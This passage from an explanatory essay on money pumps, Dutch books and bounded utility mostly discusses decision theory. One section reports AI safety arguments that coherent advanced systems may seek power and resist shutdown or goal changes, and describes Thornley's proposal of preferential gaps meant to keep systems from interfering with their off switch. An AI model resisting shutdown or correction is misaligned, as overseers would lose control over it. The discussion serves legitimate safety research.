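X is better than Y in state 1, and the agent has no preference between them in the other states, so it would have to prefer X to Y. By the same reasoning, it would have to prefer Y to Z because of state 2, and Z to X because of state 3. An agent with these preferences would be open to the same kind of money pump as the academic with her three contracts.

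Gaps in preferences conflict with an even weaker principle, which Tarsney, Lederman and Spears call Negative Dominance in *Share the Sugar* (2024). Under this principle, one gamble can be better than another only if at least one of its possible results is better than at least one of the other's. The right box satisfies this, since A plus a dollar is better than A. But Francis and Gustafsson describe a job offer that doesn't. The applicant can take $160,000 a year with 35 days of holiday, or a gamble with equal chances of $100,000 with 55 days and $200,000 with 5 days. The gamble averages $150,000 and 30 days, so the definite offer has both higher pay and more holiday than the gamble's average. Someone who values money and holidays linearly might well prefer the definite offer to the gamble, yet have no preference between that offer and either package in the gamble.

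Tarsney and colleagues use the principle to argue against incompleteness. Suppose neither an artist's life nor a banker's is better than the other. Under the first policy, a coin decides which of two people becomes an artist, and the other becomes a banker. Under the second, both have slightly better artists' lives if the coin lands heads, and both become bankers if it lands tails. The second policy gives each person a better gamble, so it seems better overall. But none of its possible results is better than any possible result of the first.

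They think that people who want to keep incomplete preferences should give up Negative Dominance, though this would also mean giving up the view that the tenant may defer to her better-informed self. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* proves that Negative Dominance conflicts with independence when an agent's preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of outcomes, and instead recommends exploring theories that drop independence. *Hard Choices Made Harder* adds another impossibility result for theories of this kind, so a defender of incomplete preferences has to give up some plausible principle about gambles whichever box the tenant takes.

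### Improvements the agent never reaches

The agent Wentworth described in 2019 trades only for what it strictly prefers, so it misses improvements that take two trades to reach. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell argue that such an agent would do better to complete its preferences.

The argument treats the agent as a committee of two people, John and David, who share a pizza and can each veto any change of topping. Their utilities are as follows:

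| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| David | 1 | 3 | 2 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy.

John and David could sign a contract that limits their vetoes. Suppose they could swap mushroom for anchovy on 20 evenings and anchovy for pepperoni on another 40. John agrees to give up his veto, and a coin toss decides whether David gives up his. On average, 20 mushroom pizzas become anchovy and 20 anchovy pizzas become pepperoni. The net effect is to replace 20 mushroom pizzas with pepperoni, and John and David each expect to gain 20 units of utility. Wentworth and Lorell argue that any agent with gaps like these in its preferences has a reason to make such a contract with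 itself, and that it will keep making them until it acts like a utility maximiser.

They present this as a sketch and point out several weaknesses. John and David must agree on which offers are likely, and they think ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade.

Thornley focuses on this last point. If John and David planned all their evenings in advance, they would see that some other plan is better for both of them than vetoing every swap, and they wouldn't need a contract to stop doing so. If they never think ahead, they will miss out on some pepperoni without knowing it, so they will have no reason to change their preferences. The argument works only if someone far-sighted chooses preferences for a short-sighted agent, as a designer might.

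Wentworth replied that even a far-sighted agent often doesn't know what offers are coming. Suppose John and David have mushroom and can swap it for anchovy, with a one-in-four chance that someone will then offer them pepperoni. John would lose from the swap, because it is worth 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.5 to him and mushroom is worth 2. David would gain, so together they have no preference and may keep the mushroom.

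Swapping might get them pepperoni and would never leave them with something they jointly like less than mushroom. But calling their refusal a mistake on those grounds relies on the principle that produced the circular preferences over X, Y and Z. Thornley rejects the principle because it produces them. The agent may therefore pass up a chance of an improvement, but not a certain one.

### Why AI researchers care

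Some AI safety researchers have used arguments about exploitation to predict how advanced AI systems will behave. They argue that an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to follow dominated strategies, and that advanced systems will avoid such strategies. On this view, advanced systems will maximise expected utility, and they may then seek power and resist attempts to shut them down or change their goals. These researchers often appeal to "coherence theorems". Thornley traces the idea to a 2007 paper by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and argues that no such theorems exist.

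The best-known theorem on the list, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, is that an agent acts as an expected utility maximiser if and only if its preferences satisfy the four axioms. It does not concern losses. The Dutch book theorem does, but it restricts an agent's credences, not its preferences. Under the complete class theorem, a policy avoids being dominated if and only if it maximises expected utility under some suitable probabilities, but the theorem assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

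Critics replied that an English summary of a theorem always leaves out some of its assumptions, and that completeness was one of these. This dispute is mostly about wording, since both sides agree that the theorems don't cover agents with incomplete preferences. The prediction about AI therefore needs a separate reason to expect complete preferences, and money pumps provide one only if the systems won't follow a policy like Thornley's. Work up to 2026 hasn't supplied that reason. Elga and Gustafsson's 2026 money pump targets agents with complete preferences, and they rely on the pumps in Gustafsson's book for agents with incomplete ones.

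Thornley has also proposed using incomplete preferences to build AI systems that don't resist shutdown. If a system were indifferent between running and shutting down, any small advantage of running, such as finishing one more task, would make it prefer to run and give it a reason to stop people from switching it off. A system with a preferential gap between the two can still lack a preference despite a small advantage. It could still prefer doing its work well to doing it badly, but it wouldn't spend resources to change whether someone switches it off.

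The proposal would fail if the gaps in the system's preferences closed over time. Suppose the system turns down a chance to shut down with its work saved. Thornley's policy then forbids it to choose a shutdown that loses the work, so it will always choose to keep running. Thornley replies that always choosing one option over another is different from giving something up to make the other less likely, and that only the second would lead a system to interfere with its off switch.

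Wentworth and Lorell concluded that their contract argument rules out the proposal unless someone finds a way to avoid it. Thornley thinks that designers can choose to leave the gaps in place, but admits that training might close them. An agent has a reason to resist any change that would make it choose an outcome it considers worse, but it might not resist gaining a preference where it had a gap, because it would still be choosing something it already found acceptable. Thornley calls this a serious limitation. Training the agent to value keeping its preferences as they are might help, though Thornley would not want to rely on it.

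## How can unbounded utility lead to a certain loss?

The case for bounding utility starts from Dutch books made of infinitely many bets, which can guarantee a loss even for an agent with coherent credences. Utility is bounded if it always stays between two fixed, finite limits.

### McGee's airtight Dutch book

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin until it lands tails. The probability that tails first comes up on toss n is 1/2ⁿ (1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on). A common version of the Dutch book from Vann McGee's *An airtight Dutch book* (1999) consists of infinitely many bets on when tails first comes up. The table gives the first four, with gains and losses in units of utility.

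| | Toss 1 | Toss 2 | Toss 3 | Toss 4 | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | −1 | +3 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Bet 2 | 0 | −4 | +9 | 0 | 1/8 |
| Bet 3 | 0 | 0 | −10 | +21 | 1/16 |
| Bet 4 (wins 45 on toss 5) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −22 | 1/32 |
| All the bets | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Bet 2, for example, has an expected gain of 9 × 1/8 − 4 × 1/4, or 1/8. In general, bet n loses 3 × 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 2 units if tails first comes up on toss n, and wins 3 × 2ⁿ − 3 units if it first comes up on the next toss. Its expected gain is 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, so an agent that maximises expected utility finds every bet worth taking.

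If the agent takes all the bets, it loses 1 unit overall, because each win is 1 unit smaller than the loss on the next bet. When tails first comes up on toss 3, the agent wins 9 on bet 2 and loses 10 on bet 3. When tails first comes up on toss 5, it wins 45 on bet 4 and loses 46 on bet 5. In the story told in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003), the bookmaker asks for a dollar without tossing the coin.

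These bets pay nothing if the coin never lands tails, an outcome with probability zero. Arntzenius and colleagues remove this exception by moving every bet one toss earlier. Bet 1 then wins if the first toss lands tails and loses if no toss ever does, so the agent loses a dollar in every possible case.

### Why the expected gains don't add up

Suppose the agent takes only the first ten bets. It loses 1 unit if tails comes up within ten tosses, which is almost certain, and wins 3,069 units if tails first comes up on toss 11. If tails takes longer than that, nothing happens. The expected gain is

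3,069 × 1/2,048 − 1 × 1,023/1,024 ≈ 0.4995

The agent accepts a likely small loss for a slim chance of a large prize. Bet 11 then replaces the prize on toss 11 with a prize of 6,141 units on toss 12. The new prize is half as likely but slightly more than twice as large, so the exchange looks favourable.

Each further bet likewise moves the prize one toss later. As the number of bets grows, the expected gain rises towards 1/2. But if the agent takes all of them, it can't win the prize on any toss and is left with only the loss.

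The same thing happens in the table if we multiply each entry by its probability and add the results. Adding along the rows first gives 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 and so on, for a total of 1/2. Adding down the columns first gives −1/2 − 1/4 − 1/8 and so on, for a total of −1. The two totals would always agree in a finite table, but they can differ here because the wins alone add up to infinity, and so do the losses. On bet 4, for instance, the possible win contributes about 1.41 and the possible loss about −1.38, and the contributions don't shrink on later bets.

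In *Countable Dutch Book Arguments*, Lopez-Wild (2026) compares this with the series 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …, which adds up to the natural logarithm of 2 in that order but may not converge in another. Lopez-Wild also gives a version of McGee's book in which every bet has an expected gain of 1 unit. The first thousand bets have a total expected gain of 1,000 units, but all the bets together lose 1 unit.

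McGee's example therefore shows that the derivation of the package principle from expected utility theory can't extend to infinitely many bets.

### How a ceiling on utility stops the book

To keep the agent betting, the bookmaker has to more than double the prize each time. Suppose nothing could be more than 1,000 units better for the agent than its present situation. After eight bets, the prize is 765 units. The ninth bet would need a prize of 1,533 units, which is impossible, so the bookmaker has to stop and the agent is left with a favourable gamble.

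A cleverer series of bets wouldn't guarantee a loss either. Suppose the agent's utility always stays between −1,000 and 1,000, and it takes a bet only if that raises its expected utility, given the bets it already holds. If the first bet raises its expected utility by 1/4, its expected utility stays at least 1/4 above where it started, however many more bets the agent takes.

Suppose that all the bets together would leave the agent worse off however the coin landed. In each of the 30 cases where the coin first lands tails within 30 tosses, the agent's total must eventually come close to its final value, which is a loss. So after enough bets, the agent would be facing a loss in all 30 cases. The chance that the coin takes longer is less than one in a billion, so with utility limited to this range, those cases could add only about two millionths of a unit to the agent's expected utility. Its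 expected utility would then be less than 1/4 above where it started, which contradicts the earlier result.

Without a bound, this argument fails because a large enough prize can outweigh any improbability.

### Must the agent take every bet?

McGee concluded that when there are infinitely many bets and no bound on utility, "no rational plan of action is available". Arntzenius and colleagues would rather not require bounded utility, and reply that the agent doesn't have to take all the bets.

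They explain why with an example that involves no chance. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and lets Eve take as many as she likes. If she takes infinitely many, she must leave the Garden of Eden; otherwise there is no penalty. She wants above all to stay, and then to have as much apple as possible. Satan tells her to think about one piece at a time. Whatever other pieces she takes, she does better with piece 1 than without it, since a single piece can't turn a finite number into an infinite one. The same is true of every other piece, so she takes them all and has to leave.

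Satan's reasoning would be sound if Eve had finitely many options. Suppose a man's green trousers look better than his other trousers with any shoes and shirt he owns. His best outfit must include them, because he could improve any other outfit by changing his trousers. But this argument works only if there is a best outfit, and Eve has no best set of pieces. Taking infinitely many is worse than taking none, and taking any finite number is worse than taking one more. Every plan she could choose is dominated, so she can't be at fault merely for choosing a dominated one. A sensible plan is to take some large finite number of pieces.

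An agent that decides on all of McGee's bets at once is in a similar position. Taking every bet is worse than taking none, taking none has a lower expected gain than taking ten, and taking ten has a lower expected gain than taking eleven. Some sets of bets have no expected gain at all. For the odd-numbered bets it would be

−1/2 + 3/4 − 10/8 + 21/16 − 46/32 + …

and this sum never settles down. There is no best set, but the agent can easily avoid the worst ones.

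The two examples aren't exactly alike, because refusing all of McGee's bets is not a dominated strategy. Any other set of bets loses money if tails first comes up on the toss where its lowest-numbered bet loses, so refusing everything is worse only in expected gain. This makes the reply stronger for bets offered all at once, since the agent always has a safe plan and would obviously be mistaken to take every bet.

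If Arntzenius and colleagues are right, an infinite Dutch book is not a sign of irrationality. Armendt faulted the victim of an ordinary Dutch book for valuing one thing in two ways. But an agent that likes each of infinitely many bets isn't committed to liking all of them together, so its only opinion of the whole set may be that it is bad.

They also argue that the puzzle is mainly about infinite sums and has little to do with unbounded utility. If friend 1 hands a dollar to friend 0, friend 2 hands two dollars to friend 1, and so on through an infinite line of friends, everyone ends up a dollar richer. A bookmaker could divide McGee's bets among infinitely many people, so that each of them risks one dollar to win slightly more than two. Each person's bet would be favourable even if their utility were bounded, as long as it was linear over a few dollars, but together they would be certain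 to lose a dollar.

This reply helps less when the bets come one after another. A bookmaker could make the offers faster and faster, so that infinitely many fit into an hour. An agent that could bind itself in advance could commit to taking only the first million bets. But suppose it can't, and is sure that its choice about one bet won't affect its choices about the others. Each bet then adds to its expected gain, so it takes them all. Arntzenius and colleagues accept this result, and also that Eve would have to leave the Garden in the same circumstances. They think such an agent's choices are rational, and that it suffers because it can't bind itself.

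### Infinite money pumps

Gustafsson thinks that foresight can protect an agent from an infinite series of offers. In his Infinite Money Pump, the agent starts with A. An exploiter offers to exchange A for A plus a little money, then for A plus a little more, and so on without end. The agent can stop at any point and keep the money it has received, but if it accepts every offer, it must give all the money back and pay a fee. Bounding utility doesn't remove this problem, because each step only has to be an improvement, and the improvements can get smaller and smaller.

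Suppose rationality required the agent to accept every offer. When it considered the first one, it would predict that it would accept all the later ones. Accepting would therefore leave it with A minus the fee, while refusing would let it keep A, so it should refuse. This contradicts the supposition, so rationality can't require the agent to accept every offer.

Gustafsson argues that it can't be rationally permissible to accept every offer either. He assumes that a choice is irrational if it could rationally lead to something worse than anything the alternative could rationally lead to. If the agent were permitted to accept every offer, accepting the first could lead to A minus the fee, whereas refusing it leads only to A, so accepting it would again be irrational.

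The argument doesn't settle when the agent should stop dealing. An agent that always stopped at the first opportunity could lose money, because the exploiter could begin by offering to go away for a small payment. The agent would pay, although it could have kept A for free. Gustafsson tentatively suggests that the agent should refuse to pay, keep A, and decline the extra money. If it planned to stop after, say, the fifth offer, it would have no particular reason to choose the fifth over the sixth, so it would find the plan unconvincing when the time came to stop.

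An agent who follows this suggestion passes up money it could certainly have had. But under every plan in the Infinite Money Pump, the agent either passes up some money or pays the fee. Gustafsson concludes that only exploitation, not missing a sure gain, is a sign of irrationality. Elga's argument against imprecise credences does rely on a missed gain of $5. But Elga's agent could have secured that gain by taking both bets, so one could still criticise that agent without criticising everyone who faces the Infinite Money Pump.

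Gustafsson's proof also requires that refusing an offer ends the dealing. Suppose instead that the bookmaker will offer all of McGee's other bets whether or not the agent takes the first. An agent that expects to take the others has an expected loss of 1.25 if it refuses the first bet and a certain loss of 1 if it accepts. It therefore accepts, so foresight doesn't prevent the certain loss.

### Losing money in two choices

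In *Infinite Prospects*, Russell and Isaacs (2020) describe Lin, who has unbounded utility and loses money after only two choices. She values every dollar equally and ranks gambles with finitely many possible outcomes by their expected value. She also prefers one option to another if the first is sure to be at least as good and might be better.

Lin has a ticket for the St Petersburg gamble. Someone will toss a fair coin until it lands heads, and the ticket pays $2 if this happens on the first toss, $4 if it happens on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. If the ticket paid nothing after toss n, its expected value would be

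1/2 × 2 + 1/4 × 4 + … + 1/2ⁿ × 2ⁿ = n

The full ticket is at least as good as this shortened one and might be better, so it is worth more than n dollars to Lin. Since n can be any whole number, the ticket is worth more to her than any finite sum. Yet it is certain to pay a finite sum, so she values it above every amount it could pay. It doesn't have an infinite price either, because if Lin owned something worth more than every finite sum, she would be foolish to exchange it for a ticket that is certain to pay less.

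One day Lin sees an advertisement from someone who wants to exchange another St Petersburg ticket for one like hers, and who will add $100. Call Lin's ticket A and the other ticket B. A separate coin decides what B pays. The return taxi fare is $50, so if she makes the exchange she will end up with B and $50, which she prefers to A. (If she didn't, she would have to prefer A and $50 to B, and the same story would work with the tickets reversed.)

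She takes the taxi. On the doorstep, she learns that B's coin first landed heads on the fourth toss, so B pays $16. The exchange would now bring her $116, but A is still worth more to her than any finite sum, so she keeps A and goes home $50 poorer. She would have done the same whatever the result, since B was certain to pay a finite sum.

Lin would have been $50 better off in every case if she had stayed at home. Staying at home was not a dominated plan, so Lin can't use Eve's excuse that every available plan was dominated.

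If she had looked ahead using backward induction, she would have predicted that she would refuse the exchange, and she would have stayed at home instead of making a wasted journey. Russell and Isaacs therefore give a variant that exploits people who look ahead.

This time the owner of ticket B is coming to Lin's home, and Lin can pay $50 to cancel the visit. If the visit goes ahead, the visitor will tell her what her own ticket, A, pays and then offer her B in exchange for A plus $100. Lin foresees that she would accept, because once she knew that A paid $16, or any other finite sum, B would be worth more to her even after the charge. But she now prefers A minus $50 to B minus $100, so she pays to cancel. She could have let the visitor come, refused the exchange, and kept both her ticket and her $50.

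Lin is paying not to learn something, much like the agent who dislikes unclear odds in Elga and Gustafsson's money pump. In both cases, the agent would reverse a preference whatever they learned.

### Is the loss anyone's fault?

Arntzenius and colleagues discuss a related game, in which the player only considers bets with finite expected gains. A lottery assigns prizes to two tickets, and one prize is always double the other. The possible prizes are $1, $2, $4, $8 and so on, with probabilities set so that, whichever ticket the player looks at, the other has a 3/7 chance of paying double and a 4/7 chance of paying half. However, if one ticket pays $1, the other always pays $2.

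The player sees what ticket A pays and can spend a cent to receive the value of B minus the value of A. If A pays $4, then B pays $8 with probability 3/7 and $2 with probability 4/7, which averages about $4.57, so this is a good deal. The organisers then erase the player's memory of A's value and reveal what B pays. Now the player can spend a cent to receive the value of A minus the value of B, which looks like a good deal for the same reason. The two differences cancel, so a player who accepts both deals loses two cents.

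Arntzenius and colleagues think the player has again done nothing irrational. Each decision was correct when the player made it, and the player's only handicap was being unable to commit to a plan.

Russell and Isaacs answer that this defence doesn't depend on infinity. It would equally excuse someone who lost money by breaking the ordinary sure-thing principle, even with only two possible states of the world. People who think that no rational requirements connect choices at different times may welcome this. But anyone who uses such losses to defend expected utility theory in finite cases can't easily dismiss them in Lin's case.

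### The countable sure-thing principle

Russell and Isaacs trace Lin's trouble to a principle that her preferences violate. A partition is a set of possibilities, called cells, exactly one of which is true. The countable sure-thing principle extends Savage's principle from finite partitions to those with infinitely many cells, each with a positive probability:

- If an agent likes X at least as much as Y given every cell, it likes X at least as much as Y overall.
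- If it also prefers X to Y given at least one cell, it prefers X to Y overall.

"Countable" means that we can number the cells 1, 2, 3 and so on. We can always do this when every cell has a positive probability, because at most ten cells can have a probability of 1/10 or more, at most a hundred can have 1/100 or more, and so on.

We can partition the possible outcomes by the toss on which A's coin first lands heads. If this is toss n, A pays exactly 2ⁿ dollars, while B is still worth more to Lin than any finite sum. She therefore prefers B to A given each cell, so by the principle she must prefer B to A overall. We can also partition the outcomes by the toss on which B's coin first lands heads. By the same reasoning, she prefers A to B given each cell, so she must also prefer A to B overall. She can't prefer each to the other, so no one with Lin's preferences can satisfy the principle.

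The finite principle doesn't lead to this contradiction. Suppose we divide the possibilities by when A's coin first lands heads, with one cell for each of the first ten tosses and a last cell for any later toss. Lin prefers B given each of the first ten cells. But given the last cell, A is a St Petersburg gamble with prizes 1,024 times as large as usual, and Lin no longer prefers B. Every finite partition has a cell like this last one.

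Russell and Isaacs argue that it would be hard to justify accepting the finite principle while rejecting the countable one, because several of the best arguments for the finite principle apply to both. Agents that violate either principle can follow dominated strategies when they learn something new. They can also be willing to pay to avoid free information, which Good's theorem rules out for agents that maximise expected utility in finite cases.

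For a further argument, suppose Lin has a friend with exactly her beliefs and values who has seen what B pays, but who may only tell her whether to make the exchange. It seems obvious that she should take the friend's advice. But Lin knows the friend is certain to advise against the exchange, and she still wants to make it.

Learning the answer to a question with infinitely many possible answers isn't unusual either. Russell and Isaacs observe that someone about to look out of a window doesn't have a finite list of everything that might be there. The argument isn't aimed at people who reject even the finite principle, and it won't persuade them.

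Bounding Lin's utility would solve her problem. Suppose a prize of x dollars has utility 1 − 1/x, which rises towards 1 but never reaches it. The expected utility of a St Petersburg ticket is then

Σ 1/2ⁿ × (1 − 1/2ⁿ) = 1 − 1/3 = 2/3

This is the utility of $3, so the ticket is now better than some of its possible prizes and worse than others. If Lin learned that B paid $2, she would rather have A, and if she learned that it paid $4 or more, she would rather have B. The news could change her preference in either direction, so she couldn't predict a reversal.

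The same is true of any agent with bounded utility that maximises expected utility. An option's expected utility is the average of its expected utilities given each cell, weighted by the cells' probabilities. When utility is bounded, this holds for infinite partitions too. So if X is at least as good as Y given every cell, X's average can't be lower than Y's. Russell and Isaacs show that a somewhat weaker condition than a bound is also enough to satisfy the principle. *Decision theory unbound* (2024) argues that unbounded utility in ethics is compatible with a desirable decision theory.

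### Credences over infinitely many possibilities

A bound on utility doesn't protect an agent from every infinite Dutch book. The agent's credences must also obey countable additivity, the rule that if no two propositions in an infinite list can both be true, the probability that one of them is true equals the sum of their probabilities. The laws of probability in the ordinary Dutch book theorem require this only for finitely many propositions.

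In an example from Arntzenius and colleagues, God has created infinitely many planets, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and will interfere with one of them. The archangel Gabriel thinks each planet is equally likely. His credence in each must then be zero, or smaller than every positive real number, because any larger credence would add up to more than 1 across all the planets. Satan offers Gabriel a bet on every planet. The bet on planet n costs Gabriel $2 if God chooses that planet and pays him 1/2ⁿ dollars otherwise. Each bet looks favourable, but if Gabriel takes them all, he loses $2 on one and wins less than $1 on the rest combined.

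No large sums are involved, so bounded utility doesn't help Gabriel. McGee's book works against an agent with countably additive credences and unbounded utility, while Satan's works against an agent with bounded utility whose credences are not countably additive.

Lopez-Wild gives a general method for constructing such books. Suppose an agent has credence 0.9 that some ticket in an infinite lottery will win, but its credences in the individual tickets add up to only 0.6. It pays 90 cents for a one-dollar bet that some ticket will win, and sells a one-dollar bet on each ticket for 60 cents in total. If a ticket wins, the agent collects a dollar and pays it to the buyer of the bet on that ticket. If none wins, no bet pays out, so the agent loses 30 cents either way.

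Philosophers disagree about whether this makes the agent irrational. According to Howson, de Finetti thought that such books beg the question. Arntzenius and colleagues think that infinite Dutch books have no force at all, and would advise Gabriel to take a large finite number of bets. Bartha (2004), in *Countable Additivity and the de Finetti Lottery*, slightly generalises the Dutch book framework so that an agent may give up countable additivity for a lottery in which every whole number has an equal chance.

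Pettigrew objects that being open to an infinite Dutch book can't be a sign of irrationality if nobody can avoid one. McGee's bets guarantee a loss even for an agent whose credences are countably additive, and such an agent seems perfectly rational.

Lopez-Wild replies that an agent can avoid some infinite books, and cites a theorem by the statistician David Freedman. Suppose a bookmaker may offer an infinite set of bets only if the agent's running total stays within fixed limits, however many bets it has taken. The bookmaker can then exploit an agent whose credences violate countable additivity, but not one whose credences obey it. Satan's bets meet this condition because Gabriel's total always lies between −$2 and $1, but McGee's bets don't because the prize grows without limit.

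Lopez-Wild justifies the condition partly on the grounds that no real bookmaker has unlimited money. An agent with bounded utility has a better reason to accept the condition, because its running total, measured in utility, can't exceed a fixed limit. Such an agent can't use McGee's example to argue that everyone is open to infinite Dutch books, since it could avoid them all by making its credences countably additive.

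## What does it cost to bound utility?

A bound on utility protects an agent from McGee's book and from losses like Lin's, but it also affects choices that have nothing to do with bookmakers. Suppose an agent's utility for saving x lives is

u(x) = 1 − e^(−x/1000)

where e is about 2.718. Utility rises with every life saved but never reaches 1. Saving 1,000 lives has a utility of about 0.63, and saving 10,000 has a utility of about 0.99995.

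Suppose the agent can either save 10,000 lives for certain or take a 99.99% chance of saving more. The second option's expected utility is below 0.9999 × 1 = 0.9999, however many lives it might save. The agent therefore saves the 10,000, even if the alternative would almost certainly save eight billion.

The results are just as strange at ordinary probabilities. Saving 700 lives has a utility of about 0.503, so the agent would rather save 700 people for certain than take a 50% chance of saving everyone on Earth. Replacing the 1,000 with a larger number leads to the same kind of choice, but at larger numbers. With a trillion, the agent would rather save 700 billion lives for certain than take a 50% chance of saving any larger number.

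### The devil's tickets

It is hard to avoid such choices without making others that look just as bad. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, and each later trade again multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. The person accepts 50,000 trades and dies that night, holding a ticket that had less than a one in 10^21 chance of giving 10^50,000 years.

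Each trade looks like an improvement, but the last ticket looks far worse than the first. A timid agent refuses one of the trades, however many years the devil adds. A reckless agent takes every trade, because it will give up any guaranteed good for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough one. An agent that is neither timid nor reckless must rank each ticket above the one before but not rank the last above the first, which violates transitivity.

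The argument doesn't depend on these numbers or on any theory of utility. Unless an agent is timid, a large enough increase in the payoff always makes up for a slight drop in its probability. A finite number of slight drops can bring the probability as close to zero as we like. By transitivity, the agent must then prefer the final long shot to the certain payoff it started with.

An agent that values years of life by the formula above is timid. It accepts four trades, which give it a 0.996 chance of 10,000 years, but refuses the fifth because that trade would lower its expected utility from about 0.996 to 0.995. An agent that follows Buchak's risk-weighted theory is still reckless if its utility has no upper limit. It values a chance p of a prize y at r(p) × u(y), where r is its risk function, so a large enough prize can make up for any probability above zero, however small.

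Beckstead and Thomas mostly set intransitivity aside. Someone who prefers each ticket to the one before, and the first ticket to the last, has circular preferences like the academic's and is vulnerable to the same money pump.

### What a timid agent turns down

A possible defence of timidity is that even a slight drop in the probability of an enormous prize is a serious loss. Beckstead and Thomas answer with a case in which each loss is tiny. A rescue machine has a 10% chance of switching on, and would then save 1,000 lives. Engineers can alter it to save 10,000, but the altered machine has a 1% chance of failing, in which case it saves only 999. A second alteration raises the 10,000 to 100,000 and lowers the 999 to 998, and so on.

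Each alteration multiplies the number of lives the machine will probably save by ten, but in the unlikely event that the machine fails, it saves one fewer person. After 1,000 alterations, the machine saves nobody if it fails, so it has a 9.9% chance of saving a vast number of people, whereas the original machine had a 10% chance of saving 1,000. A timid agent must reject an alteration in some series like this. The agent with the formula rejects the third, because going from 100,000 lives to a million adds almost nothing to its utility.

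A bound can also let a trivial difference outweigh an enormous one. Suppose a gamble gives 10^10 years of happy life if a fair coin lands heads and an hour of misery if it lands tails. A second gamble gives 10^80 years of happy life on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If the utility of 10^10 happy years is close enough to the bound, the agent chooses the first gamble, because the extra second of misery lowers expected utility more than the extra years raise it.

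Agents with bounded utility sometimes prefer long shots too. In one example, historians in a utopia have good evidence that the past was also happy, but can't quite rule out a conspiracy to hide a terrible past. One policy would modestly benefit everyone alive if the past was good. Another would give a similar benefit to only a few people, and only if the conspiracy theory is true. An agent with bounded utility may choose the second policy, because if the past was good, utility is already so close to its upper bound that even a benefit to everyone adds almost nothing.

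### Does ancient Egypt matter?

In this example, the value of helping people today depends on how well others lived long ago. Philosophers have raised a similar objection to the view that the best world is the one with the highest average welfare. On that view, whether it is good to have a child depends on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson raises the same kind of objection against anyone who isn't reckless.

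Suppose an agent cares about the total number of good lives in all of history, and assigns utility T/(T + 1,000) to a history with T good lives. The agent can either add 1,000 good lives for certain or take a 40% chance of adding 10,000. The table gives the expected gain in utility from each option.

| Good lives in ancient Egypt | 1,000 lives for certain | 40% chance of 10,000 lives |
|---|---|---|
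| None | 0.5 | 0.36 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.0 millionth | 4.0 millionths |

The agent takes the certain option if nobody else ever had a good life, but gambles if a million people had good lives in ancient Egypt. It would therefore have a reason to consult an Egyptologist, although its choice can't affect anyone who lived there.

Beckstead and Thomas give a more extreme example about distant galaxies. Let N be a trillion times n, and let the probability p be more than a trillion times q.

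| Good lives | Probability p | Probability q | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a distant galaxy | n | 0 | 0 |
| Created here by option 1 | 0 | n | 0 |
| Created here by option 2 | N | 0 | 0 |
| Total with option 1 | n | n | 0 |
| Total with option 2 | n + N | 0 | 0 |

Option 2 creates far more lives here and is far more likely to succeed. But if the agent looks at the totals, it slightly lowers the probability that anyone has a good life, in exchange for a larger number of good lives if anyone does. For some numbers like these, a timid agent won't think option 2 is better.

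The exponential formula at the start of this section avoids the simpler Egyptian problem. Adding b lives to every outcome multiplies all differences in utility by e^(−b/1000), so the agent ranks its options as before. But *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) uses a similar formula to show that such an agent's utility has no lower limit once lives can be lost as well as saved. Losing 20,000 lives would have a utility of about −485 million. The agent would therefore accept the certain loss of 5,000 lives to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of losing 20,000. It would also face Lin's problem in reverse, because some gambles would be worse than any loss they could result in.

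### Replies to the Egyptian objection

An agent could bound utility separately for each region, as in a model that Russell describes. Its total utility is the sum of one bounded utility for what happens nearby and another for what happens far away. Distant events then add the same amount to every option, so they never affect choices here. But the value within each galaxy is now capped, so moving happy people from a crowded galaxy to an empty one would improve the world even if their lives stayed exactly the same. Someone would also have to decide where one region ends and the next begins.

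Another reply is that removing the bound doesn't make distant events irrelevant either. Wilkinson illustrates this with a coin toss and a St Petersburg gamble that pays in good lives. Option H gives people here the gamble if the coin lands heads, and option T gives it to them if it lands tails. By themselves, H and T are equally good. Suppose a distant galaxy will get exactly what H would give people here.

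| Total good lives | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 and so on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability if we choose H | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 |
| Probability if we choose T | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 |

T is now better by stochastic dominance, because it replaces a half chance of no good lives with a half chance of two. So anyone who accepts stochastic dominance and cares only about the total number of good lives cannot always ignore distant events. Russell concludes that we should not trust our intuitions about ignoring them.

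Wilkinson answers that what happens in the distant galaxy in this example depends on the same coin as our options, whereas what happened in ancient Egypt is independent of our coins. Wilkinson therefore requires an agent to ignore distant value only when it is statistically independent of the agent's options. This weaker requirement still leads to recklessness if the agent is uncertain enough about the distant value. Saving some lives for certain raises every possible total by that number. If the possible totals are spread widely enough, this increases the chance of exceeding any given total by less than a small chance of an enormous gain would. The gamble on the enormous gain then stochastically dominates saving the lives for certain.

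This argument is harder to resist than the galaxy example, but as Wilkinson points out, it supports almost every verdict of expected value theory, so an agent that accepts it can hardly be averse to risk at all. Wilkinson also has to give up the countable sure-thing principle, since reckless agents violate it, and defends a weaker principle instead. The weaker principle applies only when the agent faces the same pair of options in every cell, with a constant amount added to or subtracted from all the outcomes. Both positions therefore have drawbacks, since an agent with a single bound on total value lets distant events affect its choices, and a reckless agent can end up paying to stay ignorant.

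### Is the place of the bound arbitrary?

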